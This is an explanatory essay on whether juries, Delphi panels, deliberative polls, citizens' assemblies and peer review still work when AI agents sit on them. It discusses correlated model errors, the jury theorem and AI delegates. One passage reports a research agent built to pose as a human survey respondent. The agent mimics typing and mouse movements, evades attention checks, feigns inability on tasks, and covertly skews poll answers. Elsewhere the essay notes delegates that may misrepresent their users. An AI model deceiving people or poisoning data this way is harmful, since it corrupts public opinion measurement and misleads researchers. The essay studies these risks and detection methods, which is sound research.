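# Do deliberation procedures tested on humans still work when AI agents take part?

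## Human deliberation procedures and what their promises depend on

A deliberation procedure is a set of rules by which a group exchanges reasons or estimates and then reaches a judgement. Juries, expert panels, citizens' assemblies and the referees of scientific journals all work under such rules. The rules settle who takes part, what the members hear and in what order, and how their opinions become one result. People trust the results for different reasons. Mathematicians have proved that some rules work under stated conditions, social scientists have tested others on real groups, and some have been in use for centuries. All of this support assumes that the members are human.

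Suppose a panel of twelve has to decide whether a hospital's mistake caused a patient's death, and five of its members are AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that acts over several steps towards a goal. Most run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text that produces and interprets language. The panel hears the evidence, discusses it and votes nine to three against the hospital. If all twelve members were human, nine people would have weighed the evidence and reached the same conclusion. But if the nine include five copies of one model, the majority may amount to four people and one model, against three people. It is then unclear whether the procedure still deserves the trust it earned with human members.

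UNC School of Law held a mock robbery trial in October 2025 with the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury (*AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial*, 2025). The organisers converted live testimony to text for the models. ChatGPT's first answer leaned towards conviction, Claude's leaned towards acquittal, and Grok's fell in between, but after several rounds all three voted not guilty. In the real juvenile case behind the script, a judge had convicted and an appeal court upheld the conviction. One trial cannot show which verdict was right, or whether ChatGPT changed its answer because of the arguments or merely because another juror's answer differed.

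Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the exercise, objects to AI jurors on the ground that people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. Better accuracy would not remove this objection. A procedure can be reliable, meaning it tends to give right answers, without being legitimate, meaning it gives those bound by the result reason to accept it. It can also be legitimate without being reliable.

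### Five procedures, step by step

A jury is a group of lay people who decide the facts in a trial. Court officials summon candidates at random, and the judge and lawyers question them and dismiss some. The jurors hear the evidence in open court, receive the judge's instructions on the law, then discuss the case in private and vote, often more than once. American criminal juries normally have to be unanimous. If a jury cannot agree, it "hangs", and the prosecutor may try the case again. Juries traditionally have twelve members, but Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, note that Arizona used juries of eight for most felony trials in their sample.

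A Delphi panel collects expert estimates without a meeting. A coordinator picks the experts and sends them all the same questions. The experts answer anonymously, and the coordinator returns a summary, typically the median, the spread and some of the reasons behind outlying answers. Each expert then revises or keeps their estimate. After two or three rounds, the coordinator reports the final median or the statements that reached a preset level of agreement.

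A deliberative poll measures what a population would think if it had time and good information. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. Organisers survey a random sample, then give its members briefing materials that an advisory committee with differing views has checked for balance. Participants discuss the issues in small groups, led by moderators who don't share their own opinions, and put the groups' questions to competing experts. Finally, they answer the original questionnaire again in confidence. Organisers don't ask for a show of hands or a joint decision, so the result is a set of individual opinions from before and after the deliberation.

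A citizens' assembly does aim at a joint product, a set of recommendations. In their 2020 report for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that most organisers of assemblies and similar processes choose members in two stages. They send invitations at random, then draw from those who accept until the group matches the population on traits such as gender, age, region and income. The members hear and question experts, deliberate and write the recommendations. The processes in the report, which include smaller citizens' juries, took 3.7 full meeting days on average, spread over about six and a half weeks. Nearly all were advisory, and the public authority decided what to do with the advice. Assemblies and deliberative polls are both mini-publics, small groups chosen by lot to resemble the population.

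In peer review, a journal editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to a few researchers who know its subject. Each referee writes a report, often anonymously and usually without seeing the others' reports. The authors may reply, and at some conferences the referees discuss their differences. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes.

### Proof, experiment and acceptance

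A proof or repeated experiments on groups can guarantee some property of a deliberation procedure. The proof's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and the experiments' guarantee holds only for groups similar to those tested. Acceptance by the people bound by the result also supports a procedure by keeping it in use, but people can accept a bad procedure.

Majority voting has the best-known proof, Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that larger groups are more likely to be right when members judge independently and each is right more often than wrong. Criminal juries fit the theorem only loosely, since jurors talk before the final vote and usually need unanimity. Their standing rests mostly on acceptance and on their place in law. Mini-publics rely on the theory of random sampling, which can be used to estimate how far a sample is likely to differ from the population, but the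 estimate is less reliable when some of those invited refuse. Support for deliberative polls comes from experiments with control groups, and support for Delphi panels comes from experiments with human estimators. Citizens' assemblies and peer review depend more on acceptance, and scientists still use peer review although referees of the same paper often disagree.

The classic evidence on juries compares their verdicts with judges' opinions. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges how they would have decided cases that juries were trying. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of 3,576 trials. Eisenberg and colleagues repeated the comparison for 318 trials from 2000 and 2001 and found 75% agreement, a difference that could be due to chance. When the two disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. In 19% of the newer cases the jury acquitted when the judge would have convicted,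 and in 6% the jury convicted when the judge would have acquitted. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because judge and jury can make the same mistake. The agreement rate also varied by place, from 64% in Washington, DC, to 89% in the Phoenix area.

Discussion changes few jury verdicts. *Jury Research in America*, a review of the early studies, reports that the majority on the first ballot eventually wins in about 90% of cases. On a twelve-seat panel of humans and AI agents, five members who vote the same way on the first ballot need only two more votes for a majority, so the choice of members may settle the outcome before anyone has argued.

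Deliberative polls have stronger experimental backing. Fishkin and colleagues brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in 2019, while a control group of 844 answered the same questionnaire without briefing or discussion. Of the 47 policy proposals, 26 split the parties severely at the start. Democrats and Republicans ended closer together on 22 of these, and on 20 the change was statistically significant against the control group. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Some of the effects later faded, and Fishkin invented the method he was testing. Still, the control group's opinions barely changed, and in earlier polls that separated briefing from discussion, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all.

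The proposed explanation is that partisans had formed their views without seriously engaging with the other side's arguments. That explanation doesn't automatically apply to an LLM, whose training text already contains both parties' arguments.

The evidence on citizens' assemblies is more scattered. *Impacts of citizens' assemblies* counts more than 700 mini-publics since 2004 and reports greater trust in government among people who had merely heard about one. *Deliberative Reason and the Effect of Minipublic Configurations* (2025), which compared 22 mini-publics, found better reasoning where early group-building was combined with longer deliberation. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had follow-up data on 55 cases, and in 76% of them the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. They also argue that people trust random draws because they are hard to rig. That argument concerns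 seats filled by lot, so it would need restating for a seat that somebody assigned to an AI agent.

### What AI agents are and the roles they can take

Training adjusts an LLM's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well how a text continues. Given a prompt, the model computes "a probability distribution over what the next token will be", as the philosopher Matthew Kotzen put it on the panel at the UNC School of Law event. A token is a word or part of one. A program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After this initial training, developers train the model further on human feedback to make its answers more useful. An agent combines such a model with instructions, memory, tools and software that carries out its actions and returns the results.

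Carnegie Council's *An Ethical Grey Zone* (2024) sorts uses of AI agents by what they leave people to do. Agents can support a human discussion, take part in it, or replace it. A finer division is useful because an agent that votes raises different problems from one that keeps time.

A private assistant works for one member, who still takes part in the deliberation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a tutor that explains the topic beforehand and a coach that helps less articulate participants put their views into words.

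An AI member has its own seat and speaks or votes. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026) filled all twelve seats of a simulated jury with AI members. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) placed one human judge with two LLM judges, which were not the strongest models of their time. The human judges' accuracy rose from 65% to 70% in one experimental group and from 33% to 42% in the other, while the LLM judges' accuracy did not change significantly.

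An AI delegate deliberates on behalf of a particular person. *Habermolt* (2026) lists three requirements for this: the person writes the input, the agent acts on it in the person's absence, and the person can inspect and correct what the agent said. Because a delegate represents someone, it can misrepresent them, which an AI member that represents no one cannot do.

An AI moderator manages turns, timing and conduct and takes no side. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes Stanford's platform, which runs a speaking queue and privately nudges quiet participants. More than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

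An AI mediator goes further and drafts statements meant to express what the group can agree on, either on its own or for a human facilitator to edit. Some jobs fall between these roles. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) considers an AI that rewords a citizen's contribution, which helps the speaker but also changes what everyone else reads. The paper proposes checking whether the AI rewords some groups of citizens more than others.

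### Why models tend to answer alike

Two copies of one model have identical weights, so the same prompt gives the same probabilities for the next token. Their wording can differ because the software picks tokens partly at random, but their underlying leaning is the same. Telling one copy to play a retired nurse and another a young accountant changes their prompts but not their weights.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the consequence for forecasting agents. Among agents running on the same model, errors correlated at 0.68 on average, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the agents always fail together. Ten such agents carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters, so their ten correlated votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. This number is called the effective number of votes.

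Mixing models from different companies gives limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. The paper attributes this to similar public training text, similar training on human feedback, and the same basic architecture. The correlations probably overstate the problem, because the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, so even two cautious people who had never met would show correlated errors when events surprised them both.

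Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a stricter measure on 38 models. They counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the overlap expected from each model's error rate and from tempting wrong options. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs whose writing was most alike in structure averaged 0.167. The least alike pairs averaged 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. Part of this remaining overlap may come from hard questions, which many models get wrong and people might too.

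Evidence that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions is disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 25 models and reported two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) found one dominant image and a long tail of others in the same data. It also found that 20% to 32% of answer pairs with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity, and that prompting alone could raise diversity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that findings of excess agreement can change drastically with the baseline. The natural baseline for a deliberating panel is a human panel on the same questions, and none of these measurements includes one. The case against seating copies of one model is still strong because it follows from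 how copies work, but the case against mixing models depends on how similar their answers are.

### What the procedures assume about their members

Behind the five procedures stand seven assumptions, which designers seldom had reason to write down:

- Members are distinct people, so that each filled seat adds somebody new.
- Their errors are partly independent, so that one member's mistake has a chance of meeting another's correct judgement.
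- They differ in outlook, and between them raise considerations that any one of them would miss.
- They have similar power to persuade, so that the better argument has a chance against the better speaker.
- They act for themselves and not on somebody else's instructions.
- They tire at human speed, which limits how much anyone can say, write or submit.
- Others can hold them to account for what they do in the seat.

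Human groups meet none of these assumptions perfectly. Jurors grew up watching the same television, a confident foreman can sway the others, and referees sometimes do favours for friends. The procedures include partial remedies designed for human failings, such as a moderator who draws out quiet members or anonymity that hides a famous expert's name. The table lists each assumption with the procedures that depend on it most and the property of AI agents that makes it harder to meet.

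| Assumption | Procedures that need it most | Property of AI agents that strains it |
|---|---|---|
| Members are distinct people | All five; mini-publics also need a list of people to draw from | One model can fill any number of seats, at little cost |
| Errors are partly independent | Juries, Delphi panels, peer review | Copies have the same weights; different models learned from similar text |
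| Members differ in outlook | Juries, deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies | Assigned personas change the prompt, not the model |
| Members have similar power to persuade | Juries, deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies | Agents can produce fluent, well-stocked arguments on any topic at once |
| Members act for themselves | All five | An operator writes the instructions and can change them unseen |
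| Members tire at human speed | Citizens' assemblies, Delphi panels, peer review | Agents can write without rest and in parallel |
| Others can hold members to account | Juries, citizens' assemblies, peer review | Developer, operator and user can each point to another; a penalty may not deter the agent |

A safeguard designed for people can make deliberation worse when AI agents take part. Anonymity in a Delphi panel keeps experts from deferring to a famous colleague, but if four of the panelists are the same model, it also keeps the others from noticing.

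How far each assumption fails also depends on the AI's role. An AI moderator doesn't vote, so it doesn't change the number of independent votes. But the same system may moderate every room, and any bias in how it allocates speaking turns would then recur in all of them, whereas a hundred human moderators would at least have different biases. Private assistants can reduce independence even when every participant is human. If all twelve jurors discuss the evidence with the same chatbot before the first ballot, the panel may have far fewer than twelve independent judgements.

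## Choosing the members: random selection and AI delegates

A random draw lets a mini-public represent people who didn't attend, as long as the organisers know each person's chance of a seat. The chances needn't be equal. If a draw gives young people twice the chance of a seat, the organisers can count each young member half as much.

If a share p of the population would answer yes to a yes-or-no question after deliberating, the share of yes answers in random groups of n people varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 people from an evenly divided population, this is √(0.25/200), or 3.5 percentage points, so about 95 in 100 such groups would land within 7 points of p. The size of the population hardly affects this error, so a group of 200 is about as accurate for a country as for a city.

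Human mini-publics only approximate this guarantee. The formula assumes independent answers, but people who have talked at the same table end up thinking more alike. With twenty tables of ten and a correlation of 0.05 between tablemates, the standard error rises to 4.3 points. Refusals are a bigger problem, because nobody can calculate how likely someone who discards invitations is to get a seat. A second draw can restore the balance of ages and regions, but not of interest in politics, and a lack of interest may be why people refused.

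### Ten thousand simulated citizens

If an organiser thinks 200 members are too few, they could have an LLM generate 10,000 simulated citizens modelled on them. In the best case, the model copies the group perfectly, so each simulated citizen says yes with a probability equal to the share of yes answers among the 200. The variance of the simulated result is then the sum of 0.25/200 from the original draw and about 0.25/10,000 from the simulation. This gives a standard error of 3.6 points, slightly worse than that of the 200 people alone. An analyst who counted all 10,200 as people would report a standard error of 0.5 points, about a seventh of the real one. If the draw happened to pick too many homeowners, the simulation would reproduce that excess in a group fifty times as large.

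An LLM may also add information from its training text that the 200 members don't have. Pollsters already do something similar when they estimate opinion in small groups from a statistical model and census counts. But Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task-force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, note that those statistical models have explicit assumptions, while an LLM extrapolates in ways that are hard to inspect. They call the LLM method "not a sampling design". It might still improve an estimate, but the accuracy then depends on the LLM being right about this population, and only more human answers can check that.

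The evidence so far is mixed. In several studies that Rothschild and colleagues review, synthetic answers varied less than real people's, and ChatGPT 3.5 overestimated support for the Greens and the Left in Germany's 2017 election. That model is old, and personas built from long interviews with real people have done better than those built from a few demographic traits. Rothschild and colleagues also suspect that synthetic answers are least accurate for the groups that cost most to reach, which are the groups for which an organiser would most want a substitute.

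### Impostors in online panels

Some organisers recruit from online panels, pools of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for pay. AI agents may enter these panels uninvited. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that takes on a demographic persona, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attention checks. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for LLMs but hard for people, such as reciting the Constitution. When told to favour the Republicans, it raised their share on a question about the 2028 election from 38% to 97% without changing the party affiliations it reported. In seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign, each with about 1,600 respondents, 10 to 52 such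 responses would have changed which candidate led.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a single survey's checks is much easier than staying in a managed panel, which tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it.

Estimates of how many AI agents have got into online survey panels vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms and detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's MTurk but at most 1% on any other platform. Most of the detected responses looked like they came from old-fashioned bots. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector had classified all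 249 test surveys correctly, but Westwood objects in the same article that outsiders can't examine it. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* used other tests on seven platforms and found failure rates from 6% to 41%, compared with 2.4% among people tested in person. Even by the lower estimates, the choice of panel matters a great deal.

Screening catches only some of the AI agents among volunteers, and it also turns away people. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate particular respondents to three surveys from before the spread of LLMs. They measured the chance that a detector rates a random AI submission as more suspicious than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing. The best existing detectors averaged 0.61. A method that looks at a respondent's whole set of answers reached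 0.75, because agents wrote answers of more even length and skipped fewer optional questions. When set to wrongly flag 5% of humans, this method caught 28% of the agents. At those rates, screening 1,000 volunteers, 50 of them agents, would catch about 14 agents and turn away about 48 people. Those people would tend to be the thorough ones, so the screening would itself bias the pool.

A mini-public is more exposed than a poll in one respect, because its second draw looks for scarce profiles and an impostor can claim to fit one, such as a 19-year-old farm worker. Ten impostors among 200 members, all answering yes, would move an evenly divided result to 52.5%. That shift is smaller than the standard error, so it could not be detected from the result alone. Westwood thinks that samples drawn from postal addresses are probably immune. Meeting in person would also expose an AI agent. Neither precaution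 stops a real member from using a chatbot to fill in the questionnaire at home. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident LLM text in up to 45% of submissions to some of the team's own online studies.

### Delegates that speak for real people

An AI delegate acts for a particular person, so delegates, unlike simulated citizens, can enlarge a sample. With one delegate for each of 10,000 randomly drawn people, the standard error would fall to 0.5 points. But the standard error measures only the error from random selection. If the delegates run on similar models and have a shared bias of four points towards the models' usual answer, adding more delegates won't reduce that bias. The 200 people answering for themselves would then give the better estimate.

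The public platform *Habermolt* shows where such errors can enter. When Low and colleagues described it in May 2026, it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. Each agent first interviews its user and decides what to record in a memory, a plain text that it uses in every deliberation. It might miss a reservation the user has or record a passing remark as a firm conviction.

The agent then looks through the open deliberations on a schedule the user sets and joins those where it judges its memory sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, even if the user doesn't know the topic exists. Opinions written this way had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, against 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed the user about the topic, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with "Technical safety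 governance is". The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that the agent relies on the model's defaults where its own knowledge is incomplete. Longer memories didn't make the opinions more distinctive.

Each agent also ranks candidate statements, some of which agents wrote. The Schulze method, a voting rule that compares statements in pairs, determines the winner. When somebody adds a statement later, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents revisit it. Until then, the count includes moderate support from users for a statement that neither they nor their agents have read.

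Finally, a weekly email shows the user the action that an LLM judge rates most likely to misrepresent them, with a link to correct it. The judge compares the action with the stored memory, so it can't catch a mistake in the memory. Of 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions, 8 revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may not have looked, and the platform can't distinguish the two. A correction changes what the agent writes in future but not its earlier contributions to similar deliberations.

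### Equal seats and unequal influence

Habermolt's users chose to join, and its analysis includes little about whether they were satisfied. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked that question of 746 Americans, recruited from Prolific to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each participant took part, in random order, in three processes for dividing a budget among four AI safety priorities. In one, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents playing invented citizens. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the policy, using four mock interviews for the other views.

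Participants rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they spoke for themselves, 6.9 with a delegate and 6.1 with the single model. Delegates closed just over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation on this scale, and 68% on a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Ratings of procedural fairness for delegates and direct participation did not differ significantly, though one participant wrote that their agent had been "steamrolled". These results are encouraging for delegates, but nobody in the study discussed anything with another human. When asked to imagine doing so, participants split evenly between that and using a delegate.

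A second experiment is consistent with that complaint. In it, agents representing simulated people held 5,947 budget discussions. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 got more of what their person wanted than agents on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large got less. Talkative and stubborn people also gain influence in human groups, but with AI delegates anyone can get the same advantage by changing an instruction or paying for a better model. A random draw equalises the chance of a seat, but to equalise influence as well, organisers would have to give every delegate the same model and message length, and vary the speaking order.

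Separate agents also have to coordinate, and they often do it badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent per user with a single coordinator for all users in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or a queue for software changes. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

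The group orders resemble deliberation more closely, because one user's special request had to pass intact through other people's agents. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did. Almost every team had sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it had reached that agent's working text by the time of the order in only 47% to 67% of cases. More than half of the Claude teams' runs also contained an unsupported claim about a person. That would be a serious fault in a delegate, but an LLM identified these claims and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

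Some of the remedies were simple. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for simply trying again. In the clinic, better instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. So giving each member an agent doesn't inherently produce worse results. The tasks also had measurable best outcomes, unlike disputes over abortion or taxes. In such disputes, the lower ratings that Anthis and colleagues found for a single AI may matter more than efficiency. A coordinator that speaks for everybody also puts every member's voice under one operator's control.

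### Proportional representation by query

Delegates need not talk to each other. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses an LLM to turn many written opinions into a short list of statements. It proves that the list represents the participants proportionally if the LLM answers two kinds of query perfectly. A discriminative query returns how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query takes a group and a number r, and returns, from all possible statements, the one whose r-th highest rating within the group is greatest.

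The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose n people are each assigned one of k statements, with each statement going to n/k people, rounded up or down. The list fails if at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at θ or higher but all rate their assigned statement below θ. With 100 people and five statements, this means that if any 20 people would all rate some statement at θ or higher, at least one of them must rate their assigned statement that high. Larger groups get a stronger guarantee because the rule applies to every subset of 20. In a bloc of 40 like-minded people, at most 19 can end up with a statement they rate below θ.

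To achieve this, the process asks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is best. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats with those who remain. Suppose this failed, so that 20 people all rated some statement θ or higher but each was assigned one they rated below θ. At the start of the round in which the process first set any of them aside, all 20 were still available, so the statement they all rated θ or higher had a 20th-highest rating of at least θ. The query must have returned a statement whose 20th-highest rating was at least as high. Everyone assigned to that statement therefore rated it θ or higher, including at least one of the 20, which contradicts the assumption.

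Real LLMs answer only approximately, which weakens the guarantee. By the same argument, if every predicted rating is within ε of the true one and every generated statement falls short of the best possible by at most δ, the members of a large enough group can't all end up below θ − δ − 2ε. If both errors are at most half a point on a seven-point scale, the guarantee loosens by a point and a half. The loss doesn't build up from round to round. However, ε is the largest error, not the average. A model that predicts most people's ratings well but mispredicts those of one religious minority can leave that minority without its statement, and this wouldn't show up in the model's average accuracy.

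Fish and colleagues expect the theory to still apply to future models, since better LLMs will answer the queries more reliably. This is plausible for writing statements, but predicting a participant's views has another limit, because no model can recover a view that the participant never expressed or implied.

In a trial on abortion policy, the process produced five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans. A new sample of 100 people then each rated the statement the researchers had matched to them. Of these, 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Few human committees could show a comparable result, but the ratings can't confirm the guarantee itself, because it covers every statement the process might have produced.

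### A predicted view and a considered judgement

The main argument for AI delegates is that they could represent people whom assemblies now miss. Most citizens never receive an invitation. Many people with shifts, small children or poor health can't spare the days an assembly takes, and weighting can't fully correct for those who decline. After an interview with its user, a delegate could speak for that person on dozens of questions. Anthis and colleagues add that delegates could discuss technical matters that people would need long training to discuss, or confidential information that a company or government can't release to the public. For people who would otherwise have no say, the fair comparison is between a delegate and no representation at all.

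A mini-public exists to find out what people would think after hearing the evidence and each other, but a delegate starts from what they thought before. Delegates built from interviews on the first morning of the Dallas poll would have started from the Republicans' old view on refugees, which nearly half of its supporters had abandoned by the end. The delegates could revise their positions during the discussion, but that would show how a model responds to arguments, and the person might have responded differently. In *Habermolt*, users are absent from the stage that might have changed their minds. People can still learn when they delegate. Participants in the study by Anthis and colleagues moved their own budgets by 13.9 percentage points on average when a delegate spoke for them, against 15.4 when they took part themselves. But they were following a short exercise, and a user whose agent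 joins deliberations unprompted may never read the result.

The dispute is partly empirical. Researchers could interview the members of a deliberative poll before it begins, build a delegate for each, let the delegates deliberate on the same materials, and compare their final answers with the members' own. They would have to compare person by person, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the totals. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that research on synthetic respondents includes both good matches in the totals and failures for individuals. If the delegates predicted each member's final view well, they could reasonably extend a mini-public to people who had no seat. Human deliberations would still have to continue, because the predictions could fail on a new issue or with a new model.

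## Independent judgement: majority votes and the jury theorem

Once the members are chosen, the simplest way to reach a result is to have each member judge the case alone and then count the votes. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed when we can trust such a count. His jury theorem applies to questions that have a right answer, such as whether a hospital's mistake caused a death, but not to questions of value. It concerns judgements that members form before they talk to each other.

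Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists the theorem's assumptions. There are two options, one of them correct, and each voter picks one. All voters have the same probability p of picking correctly, and p is more than one half. They also judge independently: whatever the right answer is, one voter's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. For an odd number of voters n, the majority is then right with probability

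P(n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j voters are right. This probability rises with n and approaches 1. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 90% with nine and 98% with twenty-five.

Adding two voters to the group shows why. They can change the result only if the old majority had a margin of one vote, so that the other votes cancelled out and one voter decided the outcome. The newcomers correct a wrong result if that voter was wrong and both of them are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². They overturn a correct result with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half. Below one half, extra voters make the majority less likely to be right. For example, nine voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a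 correct majority only 27% of the time.

### Errors with a common cause

If k members are each right with probability p and err independently, the share of them who are right varies from case to case with variance p(1 − p)/k. If their errors have a mean correlation of r, the variance is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large, because one member's mistake tends to come with others. The panel's effective number of votes is k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the number of independent members that would give the same variance. As k grows, this number rises towards a limit of 1/r. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives the example of a thousand members with a correlation of 0.1, whose votes are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

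Karge analyses a model of such correlations in which each voter copies an unseen opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges alone. The leader is right as often as everybody else. The correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of copying, so members with a correlation of 0.4 vote as if each of them copied the leader 63% of the time. Similar training can correlate AI members' votes in the same way.

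The effective number measures how much the vote share fluctuates, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose two panels each have a correlation of 0.19 and members who are right 70% of the time on average. In the first panel, members are right on 80% of ordinary cases but only 30% of misleading ones, which make up one case in five. A large panel will get almost every misleading case wrong, so its error stays near 20% however many members join. In the second panel, members are right on 95% of easy cases and 54% of hard ones, which make up 61% of cases. Because these members do better than a coin toss on every case, the panel's error falls towards zero as more join, though slowly.

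Aksu proves the general result for panels whose members share a common influence. As such a panel grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability of a case on which that influence makes each member more likely to be wrong than right, and adding members doesn't lower that probability.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the floor for a standard statistical model. Each member's judgement depends on a score with a shared part and a private part, both normally distributed. If the scores have correlation ρ, the floor is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between openly available models from different families, Li and Hai measured average values of ρ close to 0.6. At ρ = 0.58, members who are each wrong 20% of the time would still produce a wrong majority 13% of the time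 in an infinitely large panel. (Correlations between scores are higher than correlations between the resulting errors, so ρ can't stand in for r.)

### Nine models worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two of the three datasets, the models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common answer among 100 human annotators as correct.

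The mean correlation on the main dataset was 0.391, so the nine models gave 2.18 effective votes, compared with 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets. The majority was right on 72.0% of the main dataset's items. When Kohli simulated models with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, their majority was right on about 94%, 22 points higher. The gaps on the other two datasets were 14 and 8 points. Items that were hard for all the models explained only 7% to 14% of the 22-point gap, depending on how finely Kohli graded difficulty.

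Unanimous votes were much less reliable than they looked. All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent voters who all agreed would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

More models would hardly have helped. Five models already supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and at this correlation no number of models could supply more than 2.6. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 models on the same kinds of item and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Keeping only the best model from each family didn't help either. It lowered Kohli's figure to 1.93, and the most correlated pair, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Numerical estimates show the same pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' rough estimates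 of quantities, which makes thirty estimates equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

Some of the errors in Kohli's data may be defensible readings, since the answer key is the annotators' majority opinion. On the 51 items that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35% of annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a separate task with definite answers, choosing the better of two chatbot responses, it was equivalent to 1.99.

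Kohli estimates 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for people, about twice the models' number, but this measurement is weaker than the one for the models. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the annotators' pooled answers, treating the annotators as interchangeable, rather than following a real panel across items. The answer key also came from the same annotators, which favours the humans because a mistake that most of them shared would count as correct.

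Li, Yu and Li measure how well the models reproduce the whole spread of human opinion, which does not require a single right answer. On that measure, 32 models did about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human answers.

### Better ways to count

If the models' votes are correlated, weighting them differently might still recover the right answer. Kohli tried weighting each model's vote by its accuracy, and a statistical method that infers error rates from the pattern of agreement. Neither recovered more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset, even though the accuracy weights relied on the answer key. A third method, which gave less weight to correlated models, recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

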